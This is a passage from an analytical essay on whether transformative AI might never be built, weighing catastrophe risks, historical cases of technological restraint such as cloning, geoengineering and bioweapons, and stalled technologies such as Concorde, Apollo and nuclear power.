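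*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a model based on past cases and expert judgement. If AI helped an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent.

Safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In another of the survey's scenarios, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

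An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would also fall far short of permanently halting AI development. Ord thinks Covid may have killed more than 25 million, and OpenAI released GPT-3 during the pandemic's first few months. At 1.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic before 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, is about 17 per cent. If one in a thousand of these epidemics led to extinction or permanent collapse, the chance of a halt would be less than 0.02 per cent. One in a thousand is only an illustration, but the true share would have to be far higher for this risk to matter much.

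A more capable AI would be more dangerous, but it would also be more likely to count as transformative. A system that could plan and carry out the extinction of humanity by itself could probably do most of what human scientists do. So an AI could cause a catastrophe that prevents transformative AI from being built only if it were too weak to transform the economy but strong enough to help destroy civilisation. The AI models of the next few years may fit that description, so the danger depends on how long AI takes to become transformative.

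The distinction may also become hard to apply. Some members of the institute's panel said in 2026 that AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. If an AI misread a radar signal and a general launched missiles in response, people could reasonably call the result either a nuclear war or an AI accident.

### What would make this route likely

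The longer transformative AI takes, the more time there is for something else to destroy civilisation first. The table extends the earlier estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics over time, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Time until transformative AI | Ord | Tournament superforecasters | Tournament specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50 years | 1.7% | 0.06% | 1% |
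| 100 years | 3.4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 500 years | 16% | 0.6% | 10% |

If Ord's median date of 2038 is right, the chance that another catastrophe comes first is below 1 per cent on anyone's figures. It reaches 10 per cent only if AI takes centuries and either Ord or the specialists are right about the danger. A 500-year ban on AI would therefore raise the chance by leaving much more time for a catastrophe, unless the world used those years to get rid of its nuclear weapons and improve its defences against disease.

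The tournament's columns leave out any collapse that more than 5,000 people survive. The 2026 panel's answers imply a roughly 5 per cent chance that something other than AI will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100. If one in a hundred of those disasters permanently prevented recovery, they would add only 0.05 percentage points to the risk. If half did, they would add 2.5 points, but that would mean a world with billions of survivors, most of its libraries and much of its industry would often never rebuild.

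## Technologies given up as dangerous or wrong

International bans, national moratoria and moral refusal all depend on restraint, and supporters of a halt often point out that people have shown it before. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, names human cloning, human germ-line engineering, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. He doesn't examine these cases in detail, and biological weapons fit his argument poorly, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

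### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, compiled the longer list, which has about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, refused to develop it, or abandoned it after developing it. Some governments decided alone, some agreed with others, and some gave in to outside pressure. Maas rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well it might carry over to AGI, though he admits that the ratings are subjective. Many of the cases still need proper research.

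*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some technologies that were given up as dangerous or wrong. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee stopped work on OGAS, an early version of the internet.

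Grace's research group, AI Impacts, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers only cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work, then answer a standard set of questions about the promising ones. Their *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated and eleven plausible ones they haven't.

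The three cases are solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that infecting volunteers could have saved a similar sum during Covid, along with at least 100,000 lives. But Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, doubts that anyone could have collected most of this money. Faster vaccines would have been very valuable to the world, but it isn't clear that Pfizer could have charged for the extra speed. He considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

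Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because the compilers looked for successes, just as Ogburn and Thomas counted only things that people invented.

### Were they refused, or just not worth building?

Another objection is that people dropped many of these technologies because they cost too much or didn't work well. In a comment on Maas's essay, Gietelink Oldenziel doubted the example of electric cars. These sold as well as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and dreamed of touring. Gietelink Oldenziel found this explanation very unlikely, given how much batteries have improved since 1990.

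Maas had partly anticipated the objection. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he accepts that some projects ended because their backers thought them unworkable, expensive or redundant. Others ended because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and in a few cases he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. He adds that people can also make the opposite mistake: when a government rejects a powerful weapon as too dangerous, later observers may assume that it would never have worked. People also forget most machines that nobody built, so there may be many more refusals than he has found.

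That is a reasonable defence of the project, but not of the number 160. If concern about danger or morality was decisive in only a few cases, only those cases are relevant evidence for a refusal to build AI. Projects that ended because of cost or difficulty belong to a different argument.

The table gives a first comparison of six cases in which danger or morality clearly mattered.

| Technology | Incentive | Main means of enforcement | Restraint dates from | Has anyone broken it? |
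|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | National laws, disapproval by scientists | 1997 | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | National laws, disapproval by scientists | 2015 | Yes, in China in 2018 |
| Solar geoengineering | Very large, but shared by everyone | Disapproval by scientists, protests | 1974 | Only with tiny releases |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | A treaty without inspections | 1975 | Yes, on a huge scale |
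| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very large | A treaty with inspections, alliances, sanctions, force | 1970 | Yes, and three states never joined |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Agreement among scientists | 2024 | No |

### Human reproductive cloning

In 1996 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly. They removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell, and implanted the embryo in another ewe. They got one lamb from 277 attempts. Chinese researchers have since cloned monkeys in a similar way, and in 2013 American researchers used the method to make early human embryos as a source of stem cells. A determined clinic could therefore probably clone a person, although many pregnancies would miscarry and some children might be born badly ill.

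Nobody has shown that they have cloned a baby. Britain made it a crime in 2001, with a sentence of up to ten years, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. But the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't binding, and the United States has no federal ban, so restraint also depends on doctors and scientists not wanting to do it. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never presented the girl or any DNA evidence.

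Human cloning fits Ord's argument from moral change well, because people who could do it mostly don't want to. But they give up very little by not doing it. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a government would wait decades for any advantage, as Barnett and colleagues noted. Companies do sell clones of animals to customers who want them, such as some owners of dogs and polo ponies. We also can't be certain that no one has secretly cloned a human, since a cloned child would look like any other child.

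### Heritable gene editing

When doctors edit the genes in a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. If they edit an embryo, the change reaches every cell, including the future eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* explains why some patients might want embryo editing. Gene-editing treatments already save the lives of people with severe genetic diseases, but those people can still pass the mutation on to their children. Most of them could instead have a fertility clinic test several embryos and implant one without the mutation.

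Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015. An international summit that year said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had nevertheless been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. Their father had HIV, but clinics already had a safer way to stop him passing it on. Another woman gave birth to a third edited child the following year.

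Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China then made heritable genome editing a specific crime. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it, a few with possible exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it. The experiment therefore seems to have strengthened the rule against it, at least for a while.

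Some companies now want to change it. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Cathy Tie's New York company, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company is testing its method on cells. Another start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. The main obstacle in the United States is a clause that stops the drug regulator from considering applications to implant edited embryos, and Congress has to renew it every year. Japan's parliament, by contrast, passed a law in July to prevent the birth of babies from gene-edited embryos, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

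Only three gene-edited children are known to have been born in eight years. That is an excellent record for a rule about medical ethics, but a ban on superintelligence would need a perfect one if a single violation is enough to kill everyone. People have also had little reason to break the rule on editing so far. It will be better tested if scientists learn to do something with editing that they can't do by choosing among embryos, such as adding ten points of IQ or protecting a child against a dozen diseases at once. Parents would then have a strong reason to travel to whichever country allowed it.

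### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering offers the largest economic benefit of the six technologies. Aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. Lazard (2026) reports in *Planetary Power* that this could begin to lower global temperatures within months. The cooling would be uneven, and rainfall would change in ways that climate models can't reliably predict. Korzekwa puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which is perhaps a thousandth of the benefit and well within many governments' budgets.

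Yet since scientists proposed the idea in 1974, no government has used it, and for decades hardly anyone studied it. Korzekwa attributes this mostly to climate scientists and small activist groups, who opposed experiments partly because nobody had shown that the technology was safe, which would have required experiments. Harvard researchers, for example, dropped a 2021 flight to test equipment over Sweden after objections from the Saami people and environmental groups, and ended the whole project in 2024.

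The case also shows how much can depend on one respected scientist. In 2006 Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with particles. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

The restraint has little legal force. Countries have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, but neither passed, according to Lazard. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers think existing international law points towards not using the technology, but governments would need to agree. Some American states have banned it outright. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against such bans because they also prevent research into the risks.

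In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. The amount was far too small to affect the climate, but the Mexican government announced a ban in response. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. If so, the restraint on geoengineering will probably last until a major government decides to end it.

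That decision is becoming more likely. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasts the meeting with the mood a few years earlier, when hundreds of researchers signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a call to stop public funding for the research. The UN now accepts that the world will miss the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so the incentive to intervene is growing. A country that suffered several deadly heatwaves in a row might not care much about a scientific taboo. I think the taboo will only delay geoengineering, probably for less than a century.

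### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, attacked Chinese towns with plague during the Second World War. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. The convention, which nearly every country has now joined, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep such weapons.

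Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was easier because they added little to American military strength. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His advisers also worried that cheap biological weapons would help poorer countries more than their own.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention but then expanded their weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed infected meat. Western intelligence services suspected the truth but did not know how large the programme was until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik,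 defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The convention has never had inspectors. Soviet officials who believed the Americans were also cheating could not check, so they had little reason to stop. The US State Department has said in recent years that it thinks Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes.

This secret biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research. Thousands of scientists, many of whom knew that the work was illegal, kept it secret for well over a decade. A large data centre would be harder to hide than a laboratory disguised as a vaccine factory, but a small group working on algorithms might not be. However, no country has openly used biological weapons in a war since 1945, so the norm against using them has held up much better than the ban on making them.

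### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. In 2026 nine countries have them. According to Verfassungsblog, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, so roughly three-quarters were given up. Of the countries that gave up, South Africa had gone furthest, building six bombs before dismantling them all.

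Unlike cloning, nuclear weapons offer a government a decisive advantage within years. Limiting their spread took a great deal of effort. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors check that members don't divert uranium or plutonium from power stations. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan when they began secret programmes. Other countries have faced sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

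Enforcement on this scale stopped most countries but not all. If ten countries wanted to build superintelligence and each had an independent three-in-four chance of giving up, the chance that all ten would give up would be only about 6 per cent.

The treaty also restrains only latecomers. When physicists realised that a bomb might be possible, some, led by Leo Szilard, tried to keep the research secret from Germany. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Grace's finding that they had limited success at best. Hardly anyone refused to build the bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience before the first bomb exploded.

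Governments came closest to a real ban in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The same review cites a warning that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. MIRI's draft agreement could meet the same objection because it would let people keep using existing models, and American companies have the best ones. More hopefully, the review also finds that a frightening new technology can briefly make very ambitious proposals politically possible.

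*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* is more optimistic about restraint in general. It argues that preventing an innovation is easier than stopping its spread, because few countries have the money, education and stable laws that innovation needs, while many can copy a finished design. If that is right, judging by the nuclear record may lead us to underestimate what an early ban could achieve. But the two countries leading in AI already have everything they need to innovate, and each has reason to fear the other.

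### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, which mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Scientists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and in principle they could one day assemble a whole bacterium from such molecules.

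In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill bacteria in the wild probably couldn't infect them either. Mirror bacteria could still grow, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. An escaped strain might therefore spread worldwide and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they were safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves and stopped.

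Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed how much related work they should also restrict. Mirror molecules could serve as long-lasting drugs, because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. But chemists can make them without bacteria, so a ban on the organism would do little harm to medicine.

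This is the best example of experts refusing to take a step because it might kill everyone. It shows that researchers can give up their own projects when the danger is clear and they have other things to work on. But they have held back for only two years, and from something they couldn't yet make. We will learn much more from whether researchers still hold back when a graduate student could make it in a summer.

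### Did Japan give up the gun?

Modern cases are too recent to show whether restraint can last, so people sometimes cite Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then chose to return to the sword for more than two centuries. The Verfassungsblog essay lists this as a 250-year ban on firearms by the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603.

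Historians have disputed almost every part of this story. The shoguns restricted who could make and own guns but didn't ban them. David Howell, a historian of Japan, found that farmers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals away from crops, and domain governments continued to store guns for their troops. Gun-making did stagnate, largely because Japan had no major war for over 200 years after the shogunate crushed a rebellion in 1638.

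Even if Perrin's version is right, it would offer little encouragement for a global halt. A single government controlled all of Japan and strictly limited contact with foreigners. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers quickly began buying and making modern weapons. Historians disagree about whether Japan showed any restraint at all. If it did, it is good evidence that restraint can last under one government without serious rivals.

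### What the lasting cases have in common

Restraint has held best for cloning, gene editing and mirror bacteria. People lose little by giving up any of the three because they can get most of what they want in other ways. Scientists also objected before anyone had built a profitable industry, so no large companies lobbied against the restrictions and few careers depended on continuing the work. Few people had the necessary skills, and those who did cared what their colleagues thought.

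Restraint has worked less well for technologies with larger benefits. It has lasted longer for geoengineering than for any other tempting civilian technology, but no single country would get most of the benefit, and the need for geoengineering has only recently become urgent. Governments that wanted biological weapons made them in secret. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because inspectors could track the materials and the great powers, which kept their own bombs, were willing to enforce the rules.

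None of the six cases shows the most powerful countries giving up a weapon or technology that they expected to be decisive. Missile defence may come closest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build defences covering their whole territory, because each feared that the other, once protected, might strike first. The agreement limited a technology that both wanted, and they used satellites to check compliance. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

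Every modern case is less than a century old. The nuclear treaty is 56 years old, and the ban on possessing biological weapons is 51. Human cloning has been a realistic prospect for only 30 years. The Geneva Protocol has been in force for 98 years, but it covers only the use of weapons, and countries have violated it several times.

### How AI compares

Like nuclear weapons, the most capable AI systems need scarce equipment, which makes them easier to restrict. As with mirror bacteria, many of the people who understand AI best think it could kill everyone, including whoever builds it. That fear could be a stronger motive for restraint than the ethical objections to cloning were. In a 2022 essay, Maas listed public aversion among the conditions for restraint that AI lacked or met only weakly. The public has since become more averse, at least to data centres.

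AI still doesn't meet the other conditions on Maas's list. He thought countries found it easier to give up a technology when it needed years of work before it earned anything, and when a single institution controlled it. AI companies earn money from every new model, and several of them compete in at least two countries. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate of AI's yearly value that is well above AI Impacts' figure for geoengineering, and a company that sells AI can keep much more of the value it creates than a geoengineering company could. Korzekwa also points out that geoengineering's opponents stopped a field at an early stage, whereas AI already has a huge body of research and many people who have built careers on it.

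Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI. They can recognise a half-built nuclear power station, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for the ability to halt dangerous AI worldwide, but concedes that this has no perfect historical analogy and, for much the same reason, may need more monitoring than other technologies did. RAND compared AI with four other technologies, including encryption, and found that physical and non-physical assets pose different problems for governments. The United States tried to control the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but programmers published the code anyway, and in 2000 the government gave up most of its restrictions.

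A failed AI ban would also be much harder to repair. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its stock of enriched uranium with the enrichment plant's records. No one can do a similar check for a trained model, because it is a file. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that verifying that a developer has deleted every copy is prohibitively difficult, so governments would have to control the hardware that could run the model as well as the hardware used for training.

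On balance, these cases make a delay look more achievable than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Scientists and governments have held back valuable technologies for decades, sometimes without a treaty. But the cases give very little reason to expect a permanent halt, because restraint has been strongest for the least tempting technologies, and few technologies are as tempting as AI. I expect an AI ban to work at best like nuclear non-proliferation, with most countries complying and a few refusing.

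### Evidence that would change this view

New evidence could make a lasting refusal look more plausible. Detailed research on Maas's list might turn up a few cases where a powerful country gave up a technology it knew would work, and that its rivals were pursuing, mainly because it considered the technology too dangerous or wrong. Geoengineering could provide another case if warming kills large numbers of people in a country that could easily afford to cool the planet, and its government still holds back for the sake of others. It would then be much harder to doubt that a norm can restrain a government.

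AI itself could provide the most direct evidence that developers can give up a profitable technology. Ord wants them to avoid models whose reasoning nobody can read. Suppose such models turned out to be cheaper and more capable, but American and Chinese companies all went without them for ten years and inspectors confirmed it. The companies would be giving up much less than transformative AI, but they would still be forgoing substantial profits that their rivals knew exactly how to earn.

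Future events could also weaken the case that people will give up dangerous technologies. A legal birth from an edited embryo in the next few years would show that a taboo shared by 75 countries can give way soon after start-ups begin to invest. If someone makes a mirror bacterium despite the scientists' warning, it will be hard to argue that researchers can be trusted to refuse dangerous work.

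## Technologies that stalled because of cost or difficulty

People usually give up a technology because it costs too much or doesn't work well enough to keep its funding, not because they object to it morally. Transformative AI could stall for the same reasons, without any treaty, law or resignation in protest. The stall would have to be permanent for it never to be built, and earlier stalls give some idea of how likely that is.

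### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1963 the American government began developing an airliner that would carry 300 people at more than twice the speed of sound. When NASA tested supersonic aircraft over St Louis and Oklahoma City, sonic booms shook buildings and shattered glass. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's page *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight*, the government cancelled the programme in 1971 because of high costs and slow development. Two years later the agency banned civil supersonic flight over land.

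Britain and France built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and halved the flying time between New York and London. But it burned so much fuel that a seat cost several times as much as first class on an ordinary jet, and most flights were half-empty. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that the airlines stopped flying it after a crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

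Air forces still fly supersonic jets every day, so the capability remains. Carrying passengers at supersonic speed was unprofitable, partly because noise rules kept Concorde off busy overland routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

The 23-year stall in supersonic passenger flight may be ending. NASA's X-59, which has a very long nose to soften the sonic boom, broke the sound barrier in June 2026, and the FAA hopes to replace the overland ban with a noise standard by mid-2027. The start-up Boom Supersonic plans to deliver an airliner in 2029, but the head of United Airlines, one of its first customers, says it will take longer (quoted in Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers*, 2026). Boom fired the core of its engine for the first time on 21 November. The company will first sell the same core in gas turbines that generate electricity for AI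 data centres, according to Ryan's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (2026).

### Crewed travel to the Moon

The last Apollo astronauts left the Moon on 14 December 1972. By then the United States had been cutting the programme's funding for years. Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, calculates that NASA received 19 per cent of discretionary federal spending outside defence in 1966, just over 8 per cent when Richard Nixon took office in 1969, and about 6 per cent by mid-1973. Nixon rejected NASA's proposal for a crewed flight to Mars that would leave in November 1981, and within months he said he didn't see the need to go to the Moon six more times. Scientific American's *Down to Earth* reports that NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, largely because of tighter budgets.

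The United States had gone to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and it had won. One of Nixon's staff recalled that nobody ever gave the White House a "compelling reason to push space". The Soviet Union gave up its own lunar rocket after four failed launches, and no other country was trying to send people to the Moon.

NASA partly lost the ability to build the Saturn V rocket after it stopped production. The leftover rockets went to museums, and although NASA kept the drawings, the suppliers moved on to other work. In 2013, NASA engineers took apart an old Saturn V engine to learn how it worked, because the original builders had adjusted each engine by hand in ways the drawings didn't record.

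In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first people to travel there in over half a century (NASA, 2026). A political decision in 2017 to go back, followed by modest but steady funding, ended the stall. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and expects Artemis to spend about $105 billion by its own. NASA hopes to land in 2028, though its head acknowledged a range of challenges in October, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026).

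### Nuclear power in the United States

American electricity companies had ordered about 250 reactors by the end of the 1970s, but they later cancelled roughly half of them. The regulator approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012. Reactors remained legal under federal law throughout, but companies stopped ordering them because they had become very poor investments.

Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so companies needed fewer power stations. Coal was also cheap, and high interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Suppose a reactor costs $5 billion, and its owner borrows the money in equal yearly instalments at 10 per cent interest. The owner will owe $6.1 billion when the reactor opens if construction takes five years, and $8.9 billion if it takes 12.

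Regulation and public fear added to the delays. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators wrote many new rules, and builders had to redo work on half-finished plants. Opponents could also use the licensing process to hold up a project. On Long Island, a company finished the Shoreham reactor for almost $6 billion, but the county and the state refused to take part in the evacuation plan it needed for a full licence. In 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, and Shoreham never supplied electricity commercially.

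Regulation was not the only reason nuclear plants became more expensive to build. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. But some of the extra supervision was probably there to satisfy inspectors, so the two causes are hard to separate.

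AI Impacts counts nuclear power as a technology that some countries refused, and Italy and Germany decided to close their reactors. The American case is more useful for thinking about AI because nobody had to make such a decision. Officials added requirements one at a time, most of them reasonable on their own, until investors lost interest.

Nuclear power remained a working technology after American reactor construction stalled. Existing reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. France built most of its reactors during the American stall, and China is building dozens now. The first new American reactors after the stall opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and few companies wanted to take on a similar project.

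In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved its first commercial reactor in nearly a decade, a sodium-cooled design in Wyoming from TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates. WDEF's *US issues first commercial construction permit for a nuclear reactor in years* reports that the reactor will cost up to $4 billion and should be ready in 2030, and that Gates sees nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres. The Department of Energy describes a further $40 billion plan with Japan for small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. The commission has also proposed removing what its chairman calls "unnecessary conservatism" from its rules, which could save up to $1.86 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* (2026). That saving is about half the cost of the Wyoming plant and would be spread across the whole industry, so looser rules alone probably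 won't make reactors cheap.

### Nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the US Air Force began work on a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. A reactor would heat the air passing through the jet engines, so the aircraft would need no fuel tanks. By 1956 engineers in Idaho had run a jet engine on the ground using only reactor heat. Another team flew a working reactor in a converted bomber 47 times to test the radiation shielding, but ordinary engines powered the plane.

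The main difficulty with the nuclear-powered bomber was shielding. Enough of it to protect the crew made the aircraft very heavy, and a crash could scatter radioactive material over a town. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, before any such bomber had been built. By then the Air Force had better ways to do the same job, because it could refuel conventional bombers in the air and its ballistic missiles could reach Moscow in half an hour.

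Sixty-five years later, nobody has flown a crewed aircraft on nuclear power. But in October 2025, Russia announced that its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres. A missile has no crew to protect, so its designers could leave out most of the shielding that had caused the American effort to fail.

### Neural networks after 1969

The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting its weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights has severe limits. The simplest example is that a perceptron cannot answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise, whatever its weights and threshold.

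1. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* can't be negative.
2. When only the first input is on, the answer must be yes, so *a* is greater than *t*.
3. When only the second is on, *b* must be greater than *t* for the same reason.
4. When both are on, the answer must be no, so *a* + *b* can't be greater than *t*. But steps 2 and 3 make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*. No weights can satisfy all four conditions.

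A second layer solves the problem, but nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert suspected that larger networks would disappoint too. Most funding went to programs that followed hand-written rules. Historians disagree about how much Minsky and Papert's book mattered, since funding was already shifting to rule-based programs and computers were too slow for large networks.

Neural network research stalled for about 17 years, until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986. This method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had described the idea for neural networks in 1974, but hardly anyone noticed. Neural networks fell out of fashion again in the 1990s, when other methods did better on the small collections of data then available. They have been in favour since 2012,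 when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two graphics cards, a technology developed for video games. Bostrom's argument that neglected technologies become easier to develop fits this case very well.

AI research as a whole also went through two lulls, known as AI winters. The first began in the mid-1970s, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government and the American military cut its funding for the field. The second began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and many companies found their rule-based programs expensive to maintain. Each lasted somewhat less than a decade. Some laboratories closed, but others continued with less money, and a few people in Canada, Japan and elsewhere kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues thought it a waste of time.

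### Counting stalls that haven't ended

| Case | Stall began | Stall ended | Length so far | State of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger flight | 2003 | Not yet | 23 years | Unprofitable |
| Crewed travel to the Moon | 1972 | 2026 | 53 years | Partly lost, then rebuilt |
| New American reactors | 1978 | 2012 | 34 years | Unprofitable |
| Crewed nuclear-powered aircraft | 1961 | Not yet | 65 years | Superseded |
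| Neural networks | 1969 | 1986 | 17 years | Superseded for a time |

Two of the five stalls haven't ended, but they may not be permanent. Boom, for example, might be flying passengers in ten years. The three finished stalls lasted 35 years on average, but this underestimates how long stalls last because it leaves out the longest one. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. One simple solution is to estimate the yearly rate at which stalls end by dividing the number that ended by the total years all five have lasted.

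Dividing 3 by 192 gives a 1.6 per cent chance each year that a stall ends. At that rate, half of all stalls would end within 44 years, and about 21 per cent would last more than a century. The estimate is sensitive to a single case. If we treat the Moon stall as unfinished until somebody lands, the share that lasts more than a century rises to 35 per cent. The method also assumes that every stall has the same chance of ending each year, so we can't use it to tell whether a few will last forever.

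Famous cases aren't a random sample, either. People write about supersonic flight and trips to the Moon because both once worked and both are coming back. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of a book on failed inventions by Vaclav Smil, mentions a less glamorous case, passenger travel through near-vacuum tubes. People first proposed it more than two centuries ago, and in the 19th century some hoped to get from London to Edinburgh in minutes, but there is still no passenger service. Adding this case to the five, as a 200-year stall, raises the share of stalls that last a century from 21 to 46 per cent.

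For a permanent halt, it matters even more whether the technology worked before it stalled. Concorde flew, Apollo landed and American reactors produced electricity. If transformative AI stalled at that stage, somebody would already have built it. Only the nuclear-powered aircraft and neural networks stalled before they could do what their supporters wanted, and neural networks later recovered.

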